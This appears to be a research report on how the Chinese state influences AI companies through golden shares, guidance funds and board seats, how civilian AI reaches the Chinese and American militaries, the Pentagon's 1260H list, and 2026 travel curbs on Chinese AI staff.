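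The process in a private company usually has four steps:

1. A state fund, rather than a ministry, sets up or picks an investment vehicle. The best-known is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator, the CAC, controls.
2. The vehicle buys about 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary, normally the one that holds the operating licences and runs the service.
3. The company grants rights that an ordinary 1 percent holder would never get. According to von Carnap these can include naming a director, vetoing certain decisions and censoring content.
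4. The state's director then attends board meetings like any other director.

ByteDance is the most familiar case. In April 2021 a vehicle of the CAC's fund and two other state bodies took 1 percent of its main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to name one of three directors. The stake does not extend to ByteDance's parent company abroad. Cheng and Lim report that the CAC's fund has also bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Von Carnap mentions rumours about the news site 36Kr, the ride-hailing company Didi and the audio platform Ximalaya, and some vague reporting about SenseTime. He adds that nobody has a definitive count, but analysts think the number is small and the main purpose is control over data and content.

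A golden share can also secure media and publishing licences that a private firm might otherwise struggle to obtain. The state pays almost nothing for its 1 percent of a subsidiary. The bigger drawback comes later, when foreign governments cite the share as proof that the company belongs to Beijing.

It is less clear what a golden share adds in AI. The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the market by refusing its filing, so it hardly needs a board vote to block a product. The share does give the state earlier notice of plans, and it moves the decision inside the company. A firm can at least in theory challenge a regulator's refusal of a licence in court because the refusal is an administrative decision, but a state director's vote against a proposal under the company's own charter may not be one.

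Cheng and Lim say the veto covers matters such as investment direction and executive appointments, but their discussion of golden shares describes no case of a state director using it. They think the influence works earlier, because companies adjust their plans through an "internalized awareness of political expectations". This may well be true, but it is difficult to test. A state director might never vote no because the company avoids proposals he would oppose, or because he has few objections to what it does.

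### The national champions

The Chinese state can ask a great deal of AI companies in which it owns little or nothing, including those it designates as champions. In November 2017, fifteen ministries jointly set up the first four "national innovation platforms" for AI and gave each company a field to lead: Baidu self-driving vehicles, Alibaba Cloud city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and ten more companies joined in 2019. The companies receive state investment, help with regulation and partnerships with public bodies. In exchange, they are expected to open up and develop their assigned fields.

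Champion status gives a company limited protection. TAL Education became the champion for "smart education" in 2019, and two years later the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which was most of TAL's business.

Cheng and Lim found that the state's shareholding across all 15 champions averaged 6.17 percent as of December 2024. Ten of them had no state equity.

| Champion | Field | State equity |
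|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Video perception | 41.6% |
| Yitu | Visual computing | 23.72% |
| Ping An | Financial services | 13.43% |
| iFlytek | Speech | 13.25% |
| Qihoo 360 | Security | 0.56% |
| Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, Huawei, JD.com, Megvii, Mininglamp, TAL, Xiaomi | Various | 0 |

Their discussion does not quite match their table. They write that the state owns equity in only three champions (iFlytek, Ping An and Hikvision), but the table lists five. They also call Hikvision majority state-owned, although the state's stake is 41.6 percent. A stake that size can still give control if the other shares are widely scattered, so their point about Hikvision may hold even though "majority" is wrong. They describe Ping An both as having state-backed controllers and as having no controlling shareholder.

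The average depends heavily on Hikvision, without which it falls to about 3.6 percent. The table also covers only parent companies, or the main operating company where no parent is listed. Alibaba and Tencent therefore appear with zero state equity, although the CAC's fund has bought into their subsidiaries.

Two of the holdings come with board seats. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, agreed to buy 15 percent of iFlytek, and its share later fell to about 12 percent. As part of the deal, iFlytek set up a strategy committee to advise on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities, and China Mobile nominates at least one member. China Mobile also has a director and a supervisor at iFlytek. In return, it may not raise its stake unless iFlytek's controlling shareholders agree. An ordinary corporate investor might have negotiated much the same terms, and China Mobile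 had commercial reasons to invest, since the two companies signed a cooperation agreement on voice technology at the same time.

The chairman and party secretary of a Shenzhen state investment company sits on the strategy and investment committee of the board of Ping An, which is mainly an insurer. Cheng and Lim cite Ping An's statement that it adopted all of the committee members' opinions and suggestions in 2024, and infer that the committee has substantial influence. But the statement would also be true if the members had proposed nothing that management disliked, so we would need to know what they suggested to judge their influence.

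### Public money at one remove

Most state money reaches AI startups through government guidance funds and similar vehicles. The usual form is a limited partnership, in which one party, the general partner, manages the money and the others, the limited partners, supply it. It works like this:

1. A ministry, province or city commits public money to a guidance fund.
2. The guidance fund becomes a limited partner in a venture fund, next to private investors.
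3. The venture fund's manager picks startups, buys their shares and votes those shares.
4. The startup's share register lists the venture fund as the owner, so the city's name does not appear.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, lists an $8.2 billion AI fund for startups among the state's tools for supporting the industry. The study argues that state support has made the industry more competitive, although private firms have driven most of the growth.

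To find the public money, an analyst has to follow each shareholder back to its own owners. The result is a look-through stake, and calculating it takes only multiplication. Suppose a city's finance bureau supplies 40 percent of a guidance fund, the guidance fund supplies 50 percent of a venture fund, and the venture fund owns 12 percent of a startup. The bureau's look-through stake is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

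The same bureau may also own part of the startup through another route. If it wholly owns an investment company that supplied 10 percent of a second fund's capital, and that fund holds 5 percent of the startup, this route adds 1.00 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent, bringing the total to 2.9 percent. If the startup paid out 100 yuan in profit, the bureau's share would be 2.90 yuan before fund managers' fees.

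WireScreen examined the ownership of five leading startups using Chinese corporate records as of 6 August 2026. It sells this kind of data, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ownership is hard to see without its product. WireScreen calculated the figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek itself, while those for Zhipu come from Zhipu's listing prospectus.

- Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, has thirteen direct shareholders and no government body among them. Behind them WireScreen found 18 government bodies with 18.1 percent between them. The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 percent.
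- Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, has government bodies holding 4.9 percent and the university holding another 3.5 percent. Eight shareholders who act together control 30.2 percent.
- DeepSeek has one state holder, a national AI fund with 0.28 percent.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company, also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. WireScreen reports no total for state holdings there. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent.
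- StepFun, also from Shanghai, took money from Shanghai state vehicles and the state insurer China Life in January 2026. WireScreen has no percentages yet, because StepFun has since changed its legal form and the new register is not available.

Moonshot has the most striking number, but its 18.1 percent is spread across 18 varied bodies. The national pension fund accounts for 7.4 points, Shenzhen's finance bureau for 2.7 and the city of Yangzhou for 1, while thirteen smaller holders have between 0.1 and 0.6 each. A pension fund invests mainly for returns, and officials in Yangzhou and Shenzhen seem unlikely to agree on what Moonshot should research next. Even if all 18 could direct how the funds voted their shares, Yang's majority would outvote them on ordinary business. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds vote for matters such as a merger or a charter change, and 18.1 percent could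 not block one alone.

The state's total could be larger than 18.1 percent. That figure excludes state enterprises (4.5 percent) and guidance funds (3.6 percent), which WireScreen records separately, presumably to avoid counting some of the money twice. It also excludes 1.8 percent that belongs to state-linked insurers.

An 18.1 percent stake in Moonshot's Beijing company could also amount to a smaller share of the whole group, because other investors may hold their shares in a parent company abroad. Most of these startups began with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and an operating company in China below it. Foreign venture capital typically goes into the holding company and state money into the operating company. Chinese records cover only the operating company. Estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot run from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and Moonshot has never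 confirmed one.

State involvement in Chinese AI firms may become easier to see if more of them give up their holding companies abroad, as WireScreen says regulators are pressing them to do. StepFun dismantled its own in April 2026, Zhipu is already registered in China, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step as StepFun. Moving the whole company under Chinese law would also bring foreign investors' shares within reach of Chinese courts and regulators, giving the state power over the owners that a golden share does not.

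Private technology groups matter at least as much as the state as shareholders in these startups. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, although both train competing models. Founders must satisfy several powerful shareholders, and the state is not always the largest.

### DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek's research company was founded in July 2023, and a month later a Ningbo partnership became its registered investor, according to Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025). Liang controls that partnership.

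In April 2026, before letting in outside investors, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang bought all of the new portion himself, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. This raised his direct stake from 1 percent to 34 percent, leaving the Ningbo partnership with 66 percent. Changes to the charter need two-thirds of the votes, so he can block them with his direct stake alone.

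The June round then brought in more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*, investors such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They got no voting rights and cannot sell for five years. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself and told the investors that research came before short-term profit. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, interprets the round as securing Liang's control.

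The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got different terms. It bought into DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights. According to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, it can also sell whenever it likes. Reuters could not independently verify these details and DeepSeek did not comment, so the terms are known only from press reports. The reported amounts are consistent, however. CIW puts the fund's contribution at roughly 1 billion yuan, which at a $52 billion valuation buys about 0.28 percent, the stake WireScreen found.

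With 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, the state fund cannot outvote Liang, who controls nearly everything else. CIW's conclusion that outside companies now have two effective counterparties at DeepSeek, Liang and Beijing, is therefore too strong. CIW also writes that Beijing got the only outside "seat", but it goes on to describe a right to vote, and nobody has reported a veto. The state fund is, however, registered as a direct shareholder, and Chinese company law lets direct shareholders inspect the accounts and board resolutions. Tencent, as an investor in Liang's partnership, may have no right to see them.

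Oddly, the state fund contributed the least and got the best terms. CIW argues that Liang did not need the money to survive but wanted an agreed valuation so that he could offer researchers share options and stop them leaving. He was in a strong enough position to dictate terms to Tencent, which put in ten times as much as the state fund, but he still made an exception for the state. Perhaps the fund would not accept less and he thought refusing was too risky. This would mean the state had power over DeepSeek that its investment cannot explain. He may instead have welcomed the fund because a small official shareholder could help protect him from trouble with other officials. Public information about the round does not show which explanation is correct.

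### Money, votes and control

A state body can hold an economic share in a firm without having a vote, or control a firm with only a small economic share. The city bureau in the example above owned 2.9 percent of a startup but had no vote in it, because the fund managers voted the shares. Suppose a state group owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 51 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of a laboratory. The group's look-through stake in the laboratory is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13.3 percent. But because each owner in the chain holds a majority of the next company, the group wins every ordinary vote at A, B and the laboratory. It therefore controls the laboratory with a smaller economic share than the government bodies have in Moonshot.

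Founders use the same separation. At MiniMax, Yan Junjie's shares carry extra votes.

| Holder | Economic share | Votes and special rights |
|---|---|---|
| 18 government bodies in Moonshot | 18.1% of the Beijing company | No direct shareholding; fund managers normally vote for them |
| National AI fund in DeepSeek | 0.28% | Reportedly the only outside investor with votes; no reported veto |
| State vehicle in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary | 1% | Names one of three directors |
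| China Mobile in iFlytek | About 12% in 2021 | A director, a supervisor and a place on the strategy committee |
| Yan Junjie in MiniMax | 22.7% after a share sale in July 2026 | 72.1% of votes when the company listed in January |
| Liang Wenfeng in DeepSeek | 81.6% | Controls almost all the votes |

Among the companies in the table with a state holding, Moonshot is the one where the state has the largest economic share but the weakest formal rights. Lists that rank "state-backed" AI firms by the size of the state's stake will therefore often put them in the wrong order.

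For coherence, control means the ability to get a decision that the other side would not otherwise have taken. Votes can provide it, but so can the power to refuse a licence, cancel a contract or detain the founder, even without any shares. A state director on a three-person board can be outvoted two to one, but the other directors may vote with him if they think he speaks for the regulator. His influence then comes from the regulator's other powers, and the seat mainly gives him a place to use it.

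### What would show control

The evidence so far shows that the party and state have channels of influence inside Chinese AI firms, and roughly how extensive those channels are. There is much less evidence of how they have used them, which is what the disagreement over coherence depends on. Three kinds of event would provide such evidence.

A documented veto would be the clearest evidence of state control. A state director would have to block something the founder wanted and had reasons to want, such as a foreign investor or a new product, and the company would have to drop it. A veto of a proposal that management was already abandoning would tell us little.

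If a party committee or state shareholder removed a chief executive or chief scientist over the objections of those who held most of the votes, that could be strong evidence of state control. The US government forced out General Motors' chief executive in 2009 by threatening to withhold a bailout. The comparable Chinese case would involve a profitable AI company that needed no rescue.

The third is a redirected research plan. A laboratory might drop a model it had announced, or move engineers from a consumer product to a project a ministry had requested, and lose customers as a result. This would be the hardest to confirm, because laboratories often change their plans for ordinary reasons. A resignation letter or meeting minutes naming the state's request would help.

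In each case the channel matters as well as the outcome. If a company drops a product after the CAC refuses its filing, that is evidence of a regulator's power, which arm's-length regulators also have, and not of influence through golden shares or party cells. If a founder overruled his state director on a matter the state cared about, and the company suffered no harm in the next few years, the case that firms and the state bargain as equals would be much stronger than it is now.

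Some of this might appear in routine company filings. Companies listed in mainland China, such as iFlytek, report each year whether any director objected to a board proposal. Hong Kong's exchange requires a company to announce a director's resignation and any disagreement behind it, a rule that has applied to Zhipu and MiniMax since January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot are still private and do not have to make these disclosures.

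## How civilian AI reaches the Chinese and American militaries

State influence inside a firm, such as a state shareholder or a state director on its board, does not determine whether the military has access to its technology. China relies on military-civil fusion to supply the People's Liberation Army (PLA), while the Pentagon relies mostly on contracts that companies can turn down. If state–firm fusion makes a state more coherent, military-civil fusion should get the best civilian AI to the PLA quickly, even from firms that would rather not supply it.

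### Military-civil fusion from Deng to Xi

China modelled its defence industry on the Soviet Union's. State factories built weapons on orders from above, faced no competitors and were slow to innovate. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged these factories to make civilian goods as well. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that Deng wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy and to become more efficient itself.

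The phrase "military-civil fusion" seems to date from the late 1990s, and Hu Jintao made the idea party policy in 2007. Officials under Hu studied how other countries, including the United States, combined military and civilian research. China's policy therefore partly imitates the American practice that people now contrast it with.

Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. He wants the PLA to use civilian technology, and he wants civilian companies to compete with the state-owned defence conglomerates, which used to receive most major weapons contracts without rival bids. On 22 January 2017 the party set up a central commission to run the policy, headed by Xi, with the premier as one of his deputies. Some reference works misdate the commission to February 2014, when the party created its leading group on cybersecurity.

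Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and think the goals have stayed the same. One likely reason is that ties to fusion began to bring penalties abroad. In 2020 the Trump administration barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States over such ties, and Congress then made contributing to fusion a ground for naming a firm a Chinese military company. If a ministry publicly praises a company's work on fusion, that company may now lose American customers. Officials may also have wanted a new name because the "national strategic integration" that IGCC describes is a broader policy. Neither explanation implies that the PLA has lost interest in civilian technology.

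### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

The PLA publishes some of its purchasing online. A unit posts a request, suppliers bid, and the unit posts a notice naming the winner, usually with the price and the most competitive bids. McFaul and colleagues collected award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, used keywords and a language model to pick out those related to AI, and checked a subset by hand. They counted anything that supports the development or use of AI or autonomous systems, which can include drone simulators as well as language models.

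McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related notices. Of the 3,789 organisations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. They classified the 338 suppliers that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies where the subsidiaries named them. They use "nontraditional vendor" for a company that reports no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
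|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The first two figures for state-owned enterprises follow from the study's other numbers.)

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts that went to the 338 suppliers, more than either of the other groups, but received only about 26 percent of the disclosed money, against 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. Of the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military radars and other electronics, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National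 Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114 between them.

The PLA seems to be buying more AI. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent (the study misprints it as 16). Their disclosed value rose by 12.5 percent. Across both years, the 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. These contracts are a tiny part of China's military budget, which is several hundred billion dollars a year.

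The study counts iFlytek Digital and Sichuan Tengden as nontraditional vendors because neither reports state ownership, but both are closer to the state than that label suggests. iFlytek Digital had the most contracts, with 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of the speech company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners were iFlytek executives. iFlytek has a state-owned shareholder, China Mobile. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, had six contracts. Its founder helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute, and it took large investments from two provincial-level governments.

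Tengden is still one of the better examples of the policy working as Xi intended. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a non-state-owned company supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

The other vendors in the study are mostly small specialists. PIESAT sells satellite-data analysis and combat simulations, and JOUAV makes drones that take off vertically. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and nearly all the suppliers with under $10 million in registered capital are nontraditional vendors. Only five of the 331 suppliers with a known headquarters are in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Apart from iFlytek's affiliate, the vendors McFaul and colleagues profile are not known for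 building large AI models. The data show that the PLA draws on a wide commercial sector but provide little evidence that it gets its AI directly from the country's best laboratories.

These companies apparently bid because they want the business. A public contract can lead to private ones that the PLA awards by invitation, and military work often pays better than civilian work, where competition is stronger. Registered suppliers also receive subsidies and improve their reputations. This fits the third view of fusion, that both militaries depend on willing suppliers, better than the idea that the state forces reluctant firms to serve it.

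The study's limits matter most when people use it to judge the policy. The data come from public notices, so they leave out classified contracts, which may include the most important ones. Vendors report their own ownership, and many probably have state ties that they do not mention. Notices list at most the three most competitive bids, so if a vendor regularly came fourth, its losses would not appear in the data. The similar success rates of vendors (61 percent), research institutions (61 percent) and state-owned enterprises (63 percent) are therefore weak evidence of fair competition.

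McFaul and colleagues also do not attribute the pattern to military-civil fusion. Many of the vendors appeared between 2015 and 2017, soon after Xi's reforms began, but the whole Chinese technology sector was growing fast then. The dataset starts in 2023, so it cannot show how many private companies sold AI to the PLA before the reforms, which makes it hard to tell what the policy changed.

### What the Chinese military asks for

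Award notices name the suppliers but give little detail about the technology. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) therefore examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years, and focuses on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

The PLA asked for tools to find ships and submarines, to generate and detect deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It was especially interested in software that helps commanders make decisions, which Chinese leaders hope will make up for weaknesses in the officer corps. Most budgets were small, and deadlines were often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA is running many cheap experiments and that it publishes such specific requests partly to reach companies it has never worked with.

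But many of the requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excluded the youngest firms. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have met that condition, though some requests specified its models by name. The requests date from before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so at least some military buyers were already following the company.

A PLA request for DeepSeek's models is weak evidence of a tie between the company and the PLA, because the models have open weights and any contractor can adapt one for military use without asking DeepSeek. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with PLA links had used Meta's Llama, an American model, to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT, which does not show that Meta works for the PLA. The evidence about Alibaba's Qwen models is thinner. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only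 one that mentioned Qwen.

Probasco and colleagues cannot say whether any of the requests produced a working system, let alone one that soldiers use. Their work is also hard for outsiders to check, because the requests have since disappeared from the internet and the three researchers do not cite individual documents, since the material is sensitive.

The PLA's hardware requests may be more revealing, because some specify advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD. CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick use procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* to argue for tighter limits on such chips. John Costello, a former White House cyber official now at WireScreen, found that Nvidia chips kept appearing in PLA purchasing records after successive rounds of American export controls. The controls caused shortages, but military buyers used middlemen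 and shell companies, rented computing power, and often bought American chips inside servers described as domestic.

Nvidia disputes the importance of this. In The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, a spokesperson dismisses the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and says that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, so it has as much interest in this answer as WireScreen has in Costello's. But if Nvidia were right, it would be odd for military buyers to work so hard to get its products.

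### How the Pentagon buys commercial AI

The Pentagon also complains that its usual suppliers are slow and that the best technology is in commercial companies. Its main answer is a flexible contract called an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most federal procurement rules. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, uses these agreements roughly as follows:

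1. A military unit describes a problem in plain terms, and companies reply with short pitches.
2. The Pentagon and the chosen company negotiate terms, including who owns the software and the data. In an ordinary contract, standard clauses settle much of this in advance.
3. The company builds a prototype, and the unit tests it. The Defense Innovation Unit aims to sign the agreement within 60 to 90 days of the pitches.
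4. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can usually buy it in quantity without holding another competition.

The faster process also gives rival companies fewer grounds for protesting an award and Congress and auditors less information about what the government is paying for. In most cases at least one significant participant must be a "nontraditional defense contractor". Unlike in the CSET study, the term here depends on whether a company has recently held certain kinds of Pentagon contract, regardless of state ownership.

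The largest AI laboratories now sell to the Pentagon. In June 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for military and administrative uses, and in July Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. Contracts for software that soldiers use every day can be much larger. The Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, helps commanders find targets, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract to about $1.3 billion.

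American companies can also refuse military work. The best-known refusal involved an early part of the same project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons. Google lost the work but kept its licences, its foreign markets and its other government business. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including Palantir, and Maven grew. Google dropped its promise in February 2025 and won its $200 million award five months later.

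The refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon's access to one company's engineers but did the Pentagon little other harm, because a competing supplier was ready to take the work. The Pentagon would find it harder to let a firm go if its model had no good substitute, and the 2026 dispute with Anthropic raises the question of how far such a firm's right to refuse extends.

### The 1260H list

The American government also tries to name the Chinese companies that help the PLA. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030. A company can qualify if the PLA or certain state bodies own it, control it or are affiliated with it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. In either case it must do commercial business and operate, directly or indirectly,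 in the United States.

The 1260H list is less severe than sanctions. An older provision, Section 1237, let the president use emergency economic powers against listed companies (DLA Piper, 2026), while 1260H by itself requires only publication. Congress has since barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies from the end of June 2026 and from buying their products through third parties from 2027. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the Pentagon also may not contract with companies that employ lobbyists for listed firms.

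The 8 June 2026 update to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, added 65 entities, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent had been added in January 2025. The Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* reports a net increase of 54 entities, from 134 in 2025 to 188. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Alibaba as indirectly affiliated with the agency that holds the central government's companies, and as a military-civil fusion contributor because of an affiliation with the industry ministry, MIIT. It gives the same grounds for Baidu, and for BYD it also cites a connection with a military-civil fusion enterprise zone.

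These grounds concern ties to the state. The Pentagon does not cite any product that Alibaba or Baidu supplied to the PLA, and it does not explain what the affiliation with MIIT consists of. MIIT supervises China's telecoms and internet industries, so almost any large technology company has dealings with it. But it is more than a civilian regulator, since it also oversees the Seven Sons. The case against the drone maker JOUAV is easier to check. The Pentagon lists it partly for direct affiliation with the PLA, and McFaul and colleagues found that it had won 12 AI-related military contracts.

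Alibaba and Baidu rejected the listing. Alibaba said that it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026), and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless". BYD did not immediately reply. Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* reported that China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies.

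Alibaba also threatened legal action, and American courts hear such cases. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the phone maker Xiaomi's listing under the older law, and the Pentagon removed the company from its list. In 2025 the drone maker DJI lost its challenge to a listing under the newer law, Section 1260H. American judges can therefore block the listing of even a foreign rival's companies, though the Pentagon has had more success defending listings under the newer law.

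Diplomacy may also affect which companies are on the list. The Pentagon posted a version in February 2026, while the two governments were preparing for Trump's visit to Beijing, and withdrew it the same day without explanation. That version left out the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, but the June version, published less than a month after the visit, kept them on. A company's presence on the list is thus an uncertain guide to what it does for the PLA. Its absence is even less informative, because most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the CSET data face no American sanctions, and a small supplier that does no business in the United States cannot qualify for the list.

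### Which military gets better AI sooner

The US military has better models to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so the PLA has to use Chinese models, open foreign ones, or whatever it can obtain covertly. Probasco and colleagues accept that China trails the United States in frontier models, but they warn that the American military will not necessarily put AI to use faster.

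The figures on speed are hard to compare because the PLA often wants a finished product within three to six months of signing, while the Defense Innovation Unit's 60 to 90 days covers only the time it takes to sign. In January 2026 the Pentagon set a goal of giving its staff the newest models within 30 days of public release. It had already opened an internal portal, GenAI.mil, which began with Google's Gemini. A PLA contractor could in principle install an open-weights model on the day it is released. But both militaries have to secure and test a model before they can trust it on classified networks, and public records seldom show how long this takes.

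The Pentagon appears to be far ahead of the PLA in AI funding, though the available figures favor it. The four laboratory agreements of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, while all the PLA contracts in the CSET data have a total disclosed value of $535.5 million. The American figure is a maximum, and the Chinese figure leaves out classified contracts and the roughly a quarter of notices that give no price. American engineers also cost more. Even so, public records show the Pentagon dealing directly with its country's leading laboratories, and there is no comparable public record of the PLA doing so.

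On this evidence, the US military probably gets better civilian AI than the Chinese military, and gets it about as soon. The conclusion about speed is less certain, because a classified Chinese programme could be delivering civilian AI sooner without outsiders knowing.

There is little evidence that fusion gives the PLA access to technology that its owners would otherwise withhold. Small companies bid for its contracts willingly, and it can download DeepSeek's models for free. Neither requires a party committee or a golden share. The Pentagon depends more on the cooperation of particular companies, because most of the best American models are closed and it can use them only on terms the developers accept.

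A better test would involve a Chinese model whose weights are not public. Alibaba has withheld the weights of some of its most capable Qwen models, and it has foreign customers and an American stock listing to protect. If the PLA obtained one of those models over Alibaba's objections, that would be strong evidence for the first view. If Alibaba supplied it willingly under an ordinary contract, the case would closely resemble Google's return to the Pentagon.

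## Beijing's orders on staff, deals and exports

Chinese officials can stop an AI firm from doing something without owning a share in it or sitting on its board. In 2026 they reportedly began deciding which engineers at private firms could travel abroad. They also ordered the reversal of an American company's purchase of a startup with Chinese roots, and proposed licences for exports of the largest AI models. These measures are better evidence of coherence than party committees and golden shares, because they could deny firms and founders something they wanted.

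### What the law already requires

Foreign governments most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies ask for that help, and anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Critics abroad conclude that a Chinese AI firm would have to hand over its users' data if the security services asked. Huawei's Chinese lawyers disputed this in a 2018 filing with American regulators, arguing that no Chinese law lets officials order a manufacturer to plant back doors in its products.

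The exact wording probably matters less than the lack of an independent check. A firm that thought a request was unlawful could report the officials to the authorities above them, but the duty of secrecy would stop it from warning its customers or the press. There is no public record of an AI firm receiving such a request, but this is weak evidence either way because the firm would have to keep the request secret.

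The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives officials emergency powers once the standing committee of the national legislature decides on a general or partial mobilisation in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. Officials can then requisition civilian property, for which the state owes compensation, and take special control of sectors such as telecoms and information networks. These powers could plausibly cover a data centre. In peacetime the law mainly requires preparation, and none of the 2026 orders depended on it.

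AI firms deal much more regularly with the CAC, whose filing rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. The rules require a filing and a security assessment for services offered to the public in China that could influence public opinion. They exempt models used only for research or inside the company, and services offered only abroad. The rules do not let the CAC tell a laboratory what to train or stop it from selling to foreigners.

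Whether a firm can sue depends on which power officials use. Under the rules on technology trade, an exporter refused a licence can ask for an administrative review or go to court. But nobody can sue directly over a catalogue that applies to every exporter, and the Foreign Investment Law makes security decisions on foreign investments final. Informal instructions may be the hardest to contest because the firm has no written decision to show a judge.

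### Travel approval for AI staff

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, attributes these claims to unnamed people. They said officials had notified startup founders, researchers and executives, choosing them for their importance to the country rather than their rank or employer. It is unclear how many people the curbs cover.

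China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, which often hold their senior managers' passports. Extending these limits to private firms is unusual, but it follows a gradual tightening. Some private-sector engineers already had to report foreign trips, though they did not need permission. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid it, according to the Wall Street Journal.

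The report does not identify the agencies or their legal basis. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. One possible basis is the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lets central government departments bar a citizen from leaving if the departure may harm national security or interests. However, that law covers decisions to stop particular people. A standing duty to ask before leaving is closer to the personnel rules a state company can impose as an employer, and the state does not employ DeepSeek's engineers.

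This case is weak evidence of the firms' obedience, because the order applies to individuals and a firm can do little to refuse on their behalf. The firm is still harmed when its researchers miss conferences, its founders cannot meet foreign investors, or its recruits worry about losing their freedom to travel. No firm is known to have protested publicly.

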